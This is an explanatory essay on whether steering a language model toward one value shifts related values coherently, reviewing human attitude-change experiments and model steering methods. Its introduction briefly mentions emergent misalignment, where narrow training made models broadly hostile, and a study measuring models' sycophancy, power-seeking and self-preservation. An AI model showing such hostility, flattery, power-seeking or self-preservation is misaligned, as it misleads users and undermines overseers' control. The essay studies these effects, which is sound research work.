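# Does steering a model on one value shift its related values coherently, as in humans?

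## What would it mean for values to shift coherently?

Some of a person's values and opinions tend to go together. Since the 1960s, psychologists and political scientists have asked whether the others change when one does. Researchers now ask the same about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers often adjust one trait of a model at a time and need to know what else they have altered. They have more reason to check because training on a narrow set of bad examples has sometimes made a model broadly hostile, an effect called emergent misalignment.

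Suppose a woman hears a talk on inherited customs and comes to care more about tradition, and an engineer adjusts a language model so that its answers favour tradition. Suppose we then ask both how much it matters to obey rules, to seek out novelty, and to have power over other people. If values shift coherently, both should rate obedience higher than before, novelty lower, and power the same. But the woman might care more about tradition and otherwise be unchanged, or the model might rate everything higher. Experiments on people have had conflicting results about which outcome is usual, so the coherent pattern is a hypothesis about humans as well as models.

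### Attitudes, values and dispositions

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing. The examples in *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) range from a mosquito in the bedroom to capitalism. A value is a broad goal that guides choices across situations, such as security or benevolence. People can hold the same attitude because of different values. For example, one voter might support a ban on Sunday trading out of respect for religious custom, and another because shop workers need a day off. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist whose theory of values most of this research uses, holds that almost any attitude bears on several values and reflects a trade-off among them. A change in attitude is therefore weak evidence that a value has changed.

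A disposition, or trait, is a stable tendency of a person or model to act in a certain way. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) studies models' dispositions, which it calls "propensities", including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power-seeking and self-preservation.

Schwartz sees values as closely linked to feelings. The experiments on models measure only which of two answers a model picks, or how strongly its written answers express a trait, according to a judge. Calling this a model's "value" does not imply that the model has or lacks an inner life.

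### The Schwartz circle

Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. He reasons that acting on one value affects the pursuit of others. For example, keeping a religious fast serves tradition, usually satisfies the family's expectations too, and leaves less room for trying new things. The circle has two broad oppositions: openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) versus conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) versus self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

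The opening example comes from this layout. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines tradition as respect for and acceptance of the customs of one's culture or religion, conformity as restraint of impulses likely to upset others or violate social norms, and stimulation as excitement, novelty and challenge. Tradition and conformity share a wedge of the circle, and stimulation lies opposite them. Power is at roughly a right angle to tradition, which in the theory means they are more or less independent.

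Schwartz and colleagues treat the circle of values as a continuum, like the colour wheel, so the borders between values are a matter of convenience. In 2012 they divided it into 19 narrower values. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a 20-value version to study language models, with 18 degrees between neighbours, and takes the cosine of the angle between two values as their expected relation. Conformity to rules is one step from tradition (cosine 0.95), power over people is five steps away (0), and stimulation is eight (−0.81). Some predictions depend on how finely the circle is divided. Benevolence is next to tradition and conformity in the ten-value circle, so it should rise a little with them, but in the 20-value version caring for one's own group is 90 degrees from tradition and should not change. Power is a safer choice for an unrelated value because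 it is near 90 degrees from tradition in both versions.

In *Social values as arguments*, Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2014) trace the support for the circle to correlations between importance ratings in more than 70 nations. These correlations show which values go together across people, but not what happens inside one person when one value changes.

### Static and dynamic constraint

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes bound together by some form of "constraint", which can be static or dynamic. Static constraint is how well one attitude predicts another at a single moment. In his example, an American who opposes the expansion of Social Security probably also opposes steeply progressive income taxes. Dynamic constraint is how far a change in one attitude causes a change in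 another.

Dynamic constraint leaves open which element changes. Converse imagined a voter who favours a policy and a party that backs it. The party then reverses its position. The voter can restore consistency by turning against either the party or the policy.

Converse argues that logic is only a small part of what holds belief systems together. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower revenue and a better budget balance, but few sets of opinions are constrained this tightly by logic. The Shakers combined plain dress, celibacy and withdrawal from the world with a love of labour-saving machines, which surprised visitors who expected them to resemble the Amish. People often learn which opinions go together because others present them in "packages". Judging whether values shift coherently therefore requires stating which relations between them we expect, and those relations may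 be specific to one society or period.

Later researchers draw belief systems as networks, with links between beliefs and attitudes that go together. Brandt, Sibley and Osborne (2019), in *What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?*, estimate each link as a partial correlation, the association between two attitudes after controlling for all the others. Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, also model how beliefs change. They score every belief from −1 to 1 and multiply the gap between two linked beliefs by the strength of the link; the sum of these products measures the network's inconsistency. For example, if a person trusts scientists (0.8) but thinks vaccines are ineffective (−0.6), and the link is 0.3 (all invented numbers), the inconsistency is 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42. Raising the belief in vaccines to 0.6 would cut it to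 0.06, and so would lowering trust in scientists to −0.4. Dalege and van der Does expect people to make some such adjustment if they are paying attention to the conflict. Here too the links come from correlations, so experiments have to test the model's assumption that changing one belief changes those linked to it.

### Why a correlation is not enough

A common cause can make two values go together when neither affects the other. In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, half were raised in observant homes. In that half, 80% value tradition and 80% value conformity; in the other half, both figures are 20%. Within each half, the two values are independent. Across the whole town, however, 68% of the people who value tradition also value conformity, compared with 32% of those who don't, so static constraint is strong. But persuading someone to value tradition wouldn't change their upbringing, so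 they would value conformity as much as before.

Only an intervention can separate the two cases. Coppock and Green (2022) describe the experiment needed in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* A researcher gives randomly chosen people information chosen to bear on attitude A but not directly on attitude B, then measures both attitudes. Coppock and Green count 32 possible arrangements of cause and effect among the information, the two attitudes and an underlying belief system. If only A changes, only three arrangements fit the result, and the belief system doesn't carry the effect in any of them. If both change, no firm conclusion follows, because the information may have affected B directly.

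Experiments on models run into the same difficulty. Hunter and colleagues concede that their training examples never express only one trait, because any natural answer contains faint cues about many others. To limit this, they scored each example answer on every other trait in the study and rewrote or replaced questions whose answers showed those traits too strongly.

### Ways of changing a model

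Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that a language model uses to compute its output. Researchers have five common ways to push a trained model toward a trait, and only two of them, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, change the weights.

The simplest way to steer a model is with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, such as one telling the model to answer as someone who reveres tradition. Researchers can also put examples in the prompt. Hunter and colleagues use eight questions with answers that display the trait, and the model continues the pattern. With either method, the effect ends when the text is removed.

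Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies example answers (Hunter and colleagues used 50 per trait), and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies of its own to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Hunter and colleagues used eight replies per question and had a second language model score how strongly each one expressed the trait. With either method, the change persists in every later conversation.

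Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the researchers recorded the activations of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at one layer, for prompts that called for a trait and for prompts that called for its opposite. The average difference between the two sets is the steering vector. Adding it to the activations strengthens the trait. A multiplier sets how strongly the vector is applied, and a negative multiplier suppresses the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

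Persuading a person is not exactly like any of these. It uses words, as a prompt does, but its effects can last, as those of fine-tuning do. There is no strong reason to expect all five methods to have the same side effects.

### Spillover and the tests of coherence

Call the attitude, value or trait that an intervention aims at the target, A, and any other that the researchers measure a non-target, B. Spillover is the change in B that the intervention on A causes:

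S(A→B) = score of B after the intervention on A − score of B before it

Hunter and colleagues use this definition, but they convert their judge's 0-to-100 scores to log-odds, which stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 60 then counts as 0.40 and a rise from 89 to 99 as 2.14, before a further adjustment for how much each trait's scores vary. The definition doesn't require spillover to be symmetric. Raising tradition could raise conformity a good deal while raising conformity barely changes tradition, even though the distance between them on the circle is the same in both directions.

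Spillover is coherent if it passes four tests.

- Direction: values related to the target move the same way as the target, and opposed values move the other way.
- Distance: the effect weakens as the relation does. Conformity to rules, one step from tradition, should rise more than humility, three steps away.
- Unrelated values stay put. The measurement has to be precise enough to tell no movement from movement too small to see.
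- The pattern exceeds what any intervention would have caused, whatever its target.

The last of these is easy to neglect. In *The Neural Basis of Changing Social Norms through Persuasion*, researchers tracked 48 social norms that nobody had argued for, and agreement with them still rose by 0.14 points from a baseline of about 6.5. A study of multi-year surveys, *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys*, rests on similar reasoning: measurement error would move every attitude alike, whereas real change should move closely related attitudes together and unrelated ones independently.

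To estimate drift, the movement common to runs with different targets, Hunter and colleagues trained extra copies of their models on neutral examples. They also averaged the shift in each trait over all the runs that targeted something else. Abootorabi and colleagues steer toward each of 20 values in turn and record the effect on every other value. From each result, they subtract the average for the value steered and the average for the value measured. The remainder is specific to that pair of values, but a negative remainder may only mean that the measured value rose less than average.

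The invented figures below illustrate the tests. A researcher rates four values from 0 to 100 before and after an intervention that promotes tradition, and runs a control that promotes no value. The control raises every score by 2 points. "Net" is the change after subtracting those 2 points.

| Value | Steps from tradition | Coherent result: raw change | Net | Incoherent result: raw change | Net |
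|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition (target) | 0 | +12 | +10 | +12 | +10 |
| Conformity to rules | 1 | +9 | +7 | +2 | 0 |
| Power (dominance) | 5 | +2 | 0 | +8 | +6 |
| Stimulation | 8 | −4 | −6 | +5 | +3 |

A researcher who measured only tradition could not tell the two results apart. In the coherent result, conformity rises somewhat less than tradition, stimulation falls, and the apparent rise in power disappears once the control is subtracted. In the incoherent result, the apparent rise in conformity is no larger than in the control, power changes when it should not, and stimulation rises instead of falling.

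If tradition had a net change of 10 and the other three values had zero, the result would fail the test of direction because no related value moved. But spillover would be absent rather than disorderly, and an engineer who wanted to adjust only one trait might well prefer that.

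## When people change their mind on one issue, do related opinions follow?

In most experiments on policy opinions, changing people's minds on one issue does not detectably shift their related opinions. Researchers find such spillover more often when the topic is conspiracy theories, prejudice or food. The most thorough negative results come from Coppock and Green, so the case against spillover depends heavily on how much of it their experiments could rule out.

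### What would count as a connection

Coppock and Green draw each of their 32 arrangements of cause and effect as a diagram, with arrows between the information, attitudes A and B, and the belief system. The number follows from a few assumptions. The researcher assigns the information at random, so nothing else in the diagram causes it. The belief system may affect the attitudes, and A may affect B, but not the reverse. A belief system that affects one attitude must affect both, since otherwise it would be too narrow to count as a belief system. That leaves six possible arrows. The two from the belief system to the attitudes must appear together, so there are five yes-or-no choices and 2⁵ = 32 diagrams.

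Coppock and Green call attitudes dynamically constrained only if the information works through the belief system. In their supplementary materials, they sort the diagrams by the result each would produce. Three would change A alone, six B alone, 17 both, and six neither. Only eight of the 17 run through the belief system, so spillover is necessary for dynamic constraint but doesn't prove it.

This definition is narrower than Converse's. If a change in A directly changed B, with no wider belief system involved, Coppock and Green would not call it dynamic constraint, though it would still be spillover. The difference hardly matters for their results, because they found almost no change in B.

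### Four opinion pieces

In the main experiment, each participant read one of four libertarian newspaper opinion pieces or none. One piece argued against more tax money for railways after a fatal Amtrak crash, one argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%, one argued for replacing the veterans' health system with private insurance, and one defended Wall Street. Everyone then answered 16 questions, four on each issue. Coppock and Green interpret the pieces as sharing the theme that government wastes money and distorts markets. A reader persuaded by one piece therefore had some reason to think worse of government on the other three issues too.

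The experiment used three samples. The first came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The second, which the paper calls elites, consisted of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance, 97% of whom said they read the news at least daily. The third came from Lucid, a survey supplier, and was a preregistered repeat. The effects in the table are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person.

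| Sample | People | Average correlation across issues | Effect on target | Effect on non-targets | Spillover as a share of the target effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8.1% to 8.7%) |
| Elites | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−25.7% to 26.2%) |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24% to 5%) |

The pieces clearly persuaded people about their own subjects: 39 of the 48 target effects were statistically significant. Of the 144 non-target effects, nine were significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. After a correction for the number of tests, 35 target effects and no non-target effects remained significant. Coppock and Green surveyed both the elites and the Mechanical Turk workers again after ten days, and the workers once more after a month. The target effects had shrunk but persisted, and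 the other attitudes had not shifted to match.

The article estimated spillover at 1.4% of the target effect for the three samples combined. *Errata*, a note listing nine errors in the article, changes this to −1.7% and leaves the interval at −8% to 6%. The negative sign means little because the calculation uses random resampling, and repeated runs give estimates from −5.1% to 0.4%.

### How much does the null result rule out?

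If the whole correlation between two attitudes came from one influencing the other, raising the first by one standard deviation would raise the second by as many standard deviations as the correlation between them. That would be 0.06 on Mechanical Turk, or 6% of the change in the first attitude, zero on Lucid, and 22% among elites. So even if every link between these opinions were causal, there would have been almost no spillover to find in the two public samples. All three figures lie inside the intervals in the table. Taken at face value, the data from each sample are therefore consistent both with no spillover and with as much as the correlations would allow.

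That reading favors spillover too much, because survey answers are noisy and noise shrinks correlations. Two questions about the *same* issue correlated at only 0.39 among elites and 0.30 on Mechanical Turk. If those figures show how well a single question measures an attitude, the correlation between the underlying attitudes is about 0.22 ÷ 0.39 = 0.56 for elites and 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 0.20 for Mechanical Turk. Spillover of 56% or 20% would fall well outside the intervals. The correction is rough, since the four questions on an issue don't all measure the same thing. For example, one of the Amtrak questions asks whether new taxes would go to building or to maintenance. Still, the correction makes it unlikely that elites' opinions are correlated mainly because a change in one changes the others. Spillover among elites of up to about a quarter of the original change remains possible.

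Coppock and Green raise a different objection to their own work. An opinion piece may have persuaded the people whose opinions are least connected, while people with tightly connected opinions resisted it. The experiment would then have looked for spillover in the people least likely to show it. This objection is weaker for an intervention that moves a large share of its audience, and they tried one in their third study.

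### Closer issues

The second study used more closely related issues. Coppock and Green asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question specified employers with "deeply held religious convictions". This raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 in a repeat with nearly 3,000 people. They then asked about officials who object to issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples, a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, football coaches leading prayers, and compulsory school prayer. Answers to the five questions correlated at between about 0.3 and 0.7, far more than in the first study, yet the extra words produced no consistent shift in the other four. The only significant effect was in the repeat, where the share who would excuse the officials fell by about four percentage points, the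 opposite of what a coherent shift would produce.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who read about religious employers were answering a different question from people who read about employers in general. They may have judged the religious employer's case to be stronger without changing any attitude, in which case there was no change to spread to related opinions. The estimates are also imprecise. In the larger sample, the interval for the marriage ban extends to about half the size of the target effect.

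Coppock and Green's supplementary materials contain a similar experiment with the same weakness. Americans are much keener to spend money on "aid to the poor" than on "welfare", and the wording again strongly affected answers to the target question. Those who read "welfare" were then slightly less supportive of the government reducing income differences, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale in the first sample and 0.12 in the second. Neither result is significant alone, and Coppock and Green count both as null. Their precision-weighted average is about 0.15, with a standard error of 0.06, which would be statistically significant. One such result among this many comparisons may be due to chance, but it is in the coherent direction. Support for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, did not change.

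Coppock and Green's third study re-examined and repeated an experiment by the political scientists Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White (2018), who showed people a graph of income inequality in the United States. In one version, the vertical axis ran from 0 to 100, so the line looked almost flat. In the other, the axis covered only the range of the data, so the same line climbed steeply. The steep version raised the share of people who believed that inequality had increased dramatically from 39% to 66% in the original experiment and from 45% to 68% in the repeat. Coppock and Green reasoned that people who learn that inequality has risen should find the economic system harder to defend. Support for the system fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original data and by 0.07 in the repeat, but neither fall was statistically significant.

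Here too, both estimates are in the expected direction. Their average is about −0.10, with an interval from roughly −0.21 to 0.01, so the study limits how large the spillover could be but doesn't show that there was none. It is also unclear which direction would have been coherent, because Trump and White had set out to test the opposite prediction, that inequality makes people *more* motivated to justify the system. If some participants condemned the system and others defended it, their reactions would offset each other in the average.

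Other experiments that Coppock and Green review mostly found narrow effects. When Hopkins and Mummolo (2017) showed people senators' arguments against wasteful spending in one area, their opinions on spending in other areas generally did not change. Finseraas and Kotsadam (2017) found that contact with immigrants reduced negative stereotypes without changing opinions on immigration policy. Peyton (2020) changed people's trust in government but not their views on redistribution. Argyle and colleagues (2025) similarly found that moderating people's positions on issues did not necessarily increase democratic tolerance or reduce hostility between parties.

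### Pointing out the connection

Perhaps people would adjust their other opinions if they noticed the conflict. Coppock and Green tested this on the many survey respondents who said they wanted a smaller government with fewer services and then asked for more spending on education. They reminded a random half of these respondents of both answers and asked about education again. They then asked about five other areas of spending, including Medicare, defence and foreign aid.

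Among supporters of small government, the reminder lowered average support for spending across those five areas by 0.17 in the first sample and 0.15 in the second, on a scale from −1 (cut everything) to 1 (increase everything). People who had been reminded still leaned towards more spending, but less than the group without the reminder, which averaged 0.32 and 0.23. The result was unclear among supporters of large government who wanted to cut education spending, because the samples included only 26 and 111 of them.

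This is the only case in the article where a prompt on one question shifted answers to several others. But the participants had just been shown a contradiction in their own survey answers, and may have wanted to avoid another. Coppock and Green suggest that something similar happens in politics. Party leaders, interest groups and commentators rebuke politicians who stray from the party line, which could explain how elites come to hold consistent opinions without working out the consequences of each change. The experiment shows that a rebuke can have such an effect, but the explanation of elite opinion is conjecture.

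A milder hint did not work. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, starts from the idea that people dislike inconsistency but find it tiring to search their memory for every belief that a new fact might affect. A person makes the search only if

λ(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)² > ck

where ρᵢ and ρⱼ are two beliefs scored from 0 to 1, λ is the discomfort that inconsistency causes, k is the effort of searching, and c is a number up to 1 that becomes smaller when somebody points out the link. Suppose λ is 1, k is 0.3, and a new fact has opened a gap of 0.4 between the beliefs. The discomfort is 0.16. Without a hint the effort is 0.30, so the person leaves the second belief alone. A hint that halves the effort brings it down to 0.15, and now it is worth the trouble.

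Keskintürk tested the idea in an experiment on 2,414 Americans, also described in the preprint *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*. Except for a control group, participants saw information about either income inequality or social mobility, the chance of moving up or down the economic ladder. Some of them then read that experts see a possible link between the two. In every group that saw information, it changed beliefs about its own subject but did not significantly change beliefs about the other, whether or not participants had read about the link.

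The formula could still be right despite this result. With the hint, the estimates were in the predicted direction, but Keskintürk calls them highly imprecise. The hint also said only that inequality "may be linked" to differences in mobility, not whether more of one means less of the other, so even participants who took it seriously might not have known what to change. When shown their answers on the two issues afterwards, most participants said the answers were consistent, so they saw no conflict to resolve.

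Keskintürk reports anecdotally knowing at least a dozen researchers who have looked for dynamic constraint, usually with mixed or negative results, and says most of them never published. If that is typical, spillover is less common than the published studies suggest.

### A network that predicted the spread

The best evidence that changing one political attitude shifts related ones in a predictable way comes from Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. They ran two experiments on Americans, with 3,004 and 2,999 participants. In a first survey, they measured a range of attitudes and used the answers to build a belief network for the whole sample. They used the network to predict which attitudes would move, and how far, if a particular one changed, and preregistered those predictions. In a second survey, they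 tried to change participants' attitudes towards terrorism or banking in the first experiment, and towards crime or banking in the second, while leaving a control group alone.

The attempts changed the target attitude, and other attitudes moved as well. Those closer to the target in the network typically changed more, as they must if spillover is coherent. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt had committed to a definition of closeness beforehand, so they could not choose one to fit the results.

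They also report that changes in the target attitude generally accounted for changes in the other attitudes. This claim is less secure, because a message about terrorism probably has some direct effect on attitudes close to terrorism in the network, and that effect would also fade with distance. The people whose target attitude changed most also changed most elsewhere, but someone who reads carefully or wants to please the researcher may shift on every question without one shift causing another. For this reason, Coppock and Green refused to use that kind of analysis and instead worked by ruling out causal diagrams.

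The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Coppock and Green averaged over attitudes on separate issues, most of them barely correlated with the target attitude. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt looked at how change varied with distance from the attitude that shifted. If only closely related attitudes change, the average change across distant ones will be close to zero.

Belief networks have been worse at predicting which attitudes resist persuasion. A central attitude, meaning one with many strong links to others, should be hard to change because the linked attitudes hold it in place. Brandt and Vallabha (2023), in *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, tested this on 890 conservatives and, in two further experiments, on 1,305 and 1,293 liberals. They used moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the audience's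 own moral concerns. It persuaded people in nine of 12 attempts, and central attitudes were no harder to change than peripheral ones. If the links had much influence, they should have caused some resistance. They might spread change to related attitudes without causing resistance, but network theories predict both.

Dalege and van der Does found results more favourable to their own network model. They surveyed 979 people about childhood vaccines and genetically modified food several times, over about 30 days on average. People whose beliefs were more inconsistent at one point changed them more afterwards and tended to become more consistent. However, careless answers could produce the same pattern by making a person look inconsistent in one survey but not in the next.

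### Where spillover did appear

Coppock and Green mention one clear exception to the narrow effects in their review. Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent canvassers to voters' doors to talk about transgender rights, and the conversations changed opinions on both transgender and gay rights. The two causes are close, and many people would see them as one. But talking about prejudice may have made a case for both groups at once, so the experiment may not have targeted only one issue.

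Belief in conspiracy theories is the best-measured case. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in a three-round written conversation averaging just over eight minutes. A control group chatted with the same model about an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. In the first of two studies, belief in the chosen theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

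Participants in that study also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after. Excluding any theory they had discussed, average belief fell by 3.05 points among those who had argued with the model and rose by 1.64 in the control group. The net fall of 4.7 points is 28% of the effect on the theory they discussed. For theories that participants had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points, against 3.3 in the control group. This net fall of 6.1 points was still 5.3 points two months later. Some fall is expected even in the control group, because scores selected for being high tend to be lower when measured again.

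Those figures come from the 2024 version of the study, which Costello and colleagues have since corrected. Phelan explains in a notice for the American Association for the Advancement of Science that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, which they released in September 2026, cover 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. The accompanying summary still reports an effect of about 20% on the chosen theory and a drop in belief in other theories, though the exact size of that drop may have changed.

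The other conspiracies, which Costello and colleagues call "unrelated", differ in subject, but people who believe one tend to believe others. The 15 ratings have a reliability of 0.90, which implies an average correlation of about 0.38 between any two of them, well above any correlation between issues in the op-ed experiment. It is less clear that a change in one belief caused the others to change. According to Costello and colleagues, the model offered ordinary explanations for suspicious events and encouraged critical thinking. Somebody who learns to ask why no insider ever came forward about the moon landing can ask the same about other theories, whether or not they still hold the original belief.

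In a later experiment of the same type, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue with some of them. Rand, one of the researchers, reports that belief in antisemitic conspiracies fell substantially and that participants who had viewed Jews unfavourably came to view them more favourably. Their feelings changed in a direction consistent with the change in belief, though here too the two were closely linked to begin with, since the theory is itself an accusation against Jews.

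García-Arch, Ballestero-Arnau and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored and Propagated Updating Within Pseudoscientific Belief Systems*, tested whether feedback on one statement changes people's ratings of others. They had 300 Americans rate 20 pseudoscientific statements, such as that Reiki, a form of healing with the hands, can cure illness. Participants then rated all 20 again, and after each rating they saw how strongly other Americans agreed with that statement. Because the feedback came after the rating, only feedback on *earlier* statements could affect an answer. As the task went on, people's ratings came closer to the averages they were about to see.

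García-Arch and colleagues compared five mathematical models of how feedback on one statement affects people's ratings of others. One model fitted about 84% of participants best. In it, surprising feedback on one statement shifts the ratings of other statements in proportion to how strongly they correlate with it. The model then averages the result with the person's original rating, which received an average weight of 0.73. For example, if a person first rated a statement 5 out of 7 and the feedback on related statements pointed to 3, the new rating would be 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 3 = 4.46. According to this model, related beliefs do shift, but they stay close to where they were.

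However, of the five accounts compared, one allowed no learning and the other four all had learning spread along correlations between beliefs. None described a participant who noticed that other people were more sceptical or more credulous than expected and adjusted every answer by the same amount. The study also had no group without feedback. It therefore shows that earlier feedback probably mattered, but not that its effects followed the links between beliefs.

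### What seems to separate spread from no spread?

Closeness between issues is the best-supported explanation for when opinion change spills over. In the op-ed experiment, correlations across issues were between 0.00 and 0.22, and spillover was too small to detect. The conspiracy ratings correlated at roughly 0.38, with spillover of about 28%. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt also found more spillover between closer issues, and their evidence is better because it comes from comparisons within single experiments rather than between studies that differ in almost everything else. Coppock and Green's study of religious objections is the exception, since answers to the questions correlated well but did not shift coherently. However, the wording used in that study may not have changed people's attitudes.

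Which opinions are closely linked may also differ from person to person. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), participants answered a language model's questions about an attitude they held strongly, and the model identified the belief they described as central to it. Some then read a factual argument against that belief, while others read one against a relevant belief they had not mentioned. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they targeted, but the argument against the central belief changed the attitude more, and the change lasted longer. A map of how opinions correlate across a population would not show these individual differences, because it gives everyone the same links.

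A larger initial change at least makes spillover easier to detect. If spillover were always 20% of the target effect, the elites' shift of 0.22 standard deviations would have moved other attitudes by about 0.04, which is easy to lose in the noise. The conversations about conspiracies moved their target by 1.15 standard deviations, and 20% of that would be 0.23. Whether a larger share of the change also spills over when the change is larger is conjecture. Keskintürk's formula implies that it could, because it assumes people can ignore an inconsistency until it becomes large enough to bother them. More than a quarter of those who argued with GPT-4 Turbo ended up below the midpoint of the scale, no longer believing their conspiracy theory. An op-ed that slightly changes a reader's view of the tax code seldom creates as much inconsistency to resolve. But the inequality graph changed the minds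 of about a quarter of its audience and had at most a small effect on their view of the economic system, so even a large change may not spread far.

Depth of thought is a plausible third condition, but there is little direct evidence for it. Psychologists have long had mixed results when studying indirect attitude change, in which a message changes attitudes toward things it never mentions. In *Extended Persuasion*, Bustos, Paredes and colleagues (2025) proposed that the results vary with elaboration, or how much a person thinks about the message. In one study, 213 students listed good or bad points of the Mediterranean diet and later rated overweight people. In the other, 157 adults read a message for or against coffee and then gave their opinion of chocolate. While they read, half had to remember a three-digit number and half an 11-digit number, which left less attention for the arguments.

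The coffee message also affected attitudes toward chocolate. People who read the favourable version rated coffee about one point higher on a nine-point scale than those who read the hostile one, and rated chocolate roughly 0.6 points higher. The two attitudes correlated at 0.51, which fits the pattern of effects spreading between closely related attitudes. In the diet study, the effect on ratings of overweight people was not significant.

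Bustos and colleagues conclude that thinking harder produces more indirect change, because attitudes to coffee predicted attitudes to chocolate about twice as well among people with the short number as among people with the long one. But both attitudes were measured after the message, so the correlation between them shows only static constraint. The direct test is whether the message changed opinions of chocolate more when people could think about it, and the difference was not significant. In the diet study, the direct test also failed to support the claim. With samples this small, the studies could have missed a real difference, so the idea remains open.

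The conversations about conspiracies, which showed the clearest spillover, dealt with beliefs that already went together, kept people thinking for several minutes, and produced an unusually large initial change. The op-eds were weaker on all three counts. To find out which of these conditions matters, a researcher could have the same model argue with people about a conspiracy theory and about a tax, vary how long it argues, and then measure their opinions on both closely and distantly related issues.

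## Do people's basic values move together when one is changed?

Basic values seem more likely than policy opinions to shift together, though the evidence is thin. In the most direct experiment, students who raised one group of values in their rankings lowered the opposed group and left unrelated groups about where they were. But the experiment was small, measured change only within a single session, and used a ranking task, in which some values have to fall whenever others rise.

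### Why values might differ from opinions

Schwartz's theory has only ten basic values, and everyday choices keep setting them against each other. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. Complying serves conformity and security but violates self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. An employee who had come to care more about both conformity and self-direction would feel torn every time this happened, and Bardi and colleagues expect the repeated discomfort to push one of the two values down eventually. By contrast, a person can hold hundreds of political opinions without noticing that two of them clash. For example, a voter who dislikes spending on railways but likes the veterans' health system rarely has to choose between those views.

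Values may also be harder to change. Bardi and Goodwin (2011), in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, argue that people tend to forget or reinterpret events that don't fit their values, so a single challenge usually has only a temporary effect. But many people have never had to defend their values, and Maio and Olson (1998) found that just asking people for their reasons for a value could change how important they thought it was.

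### Promoting one group of values

In the 1970s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach developed a technique called value self-confrontation. The researcher gives people feedback that makes them dissatisfied with how well one of their values fits their self-image as competent or moral, and they reduce the dissatisfaction by changing their priorities. Rokeach thought other values would shift too, but he had no theory of which ones. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues used the Schwartz circle to predict which values would shift.

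Their first experiment included 175 Cardiff University students, nine of whom they excluded for suspecting its purpose. Each student ranked 16 values, four from each of the circle's four broad groups. A control group then did a memory exercise, while the other students saw what they believed was the average ranking at their university. Maio and colleagues had invented this ranking and put the four values from one broad group at the top. The students compared it with their own ranking, read about the kind of people who hold those top values, and explained in writing why students cared about them. Finally, they ranked 16 different values. For example, students who had seen loyalty, equality, helpfulness and world peace promoted now ranked forgiveness, honesty, social justice and broad-mindedness, among others.

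The table shows how many places each group of values rose or fell on average.

| Values promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

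In all four conditions, the promoted group of values rose, the opposed group fell, and neither unrelated group differed significantly from the control. Judging from the standard errors and about 33 students per condition, the rises and falls were roughly two standard deviations, compared with 0.42 for the op-eds on Mechanical Turk. Some students may simply have been fitting in with what they thought their peers believed.

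However, they could not have copied the fall in opposed values from the invented ranking, because that ranking placed opposed values no lower on average than unrelated ones. This makes the fall better evidence of spillover than the rise in related values. The text promoting self-transcendence described people who tolerate others and protect everyone's welfare, which comes close to naming broad-mindedness and social justice. It did not mention wealth or authority, but self-enhancement values such as these still fell.

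### What a ranking can hide

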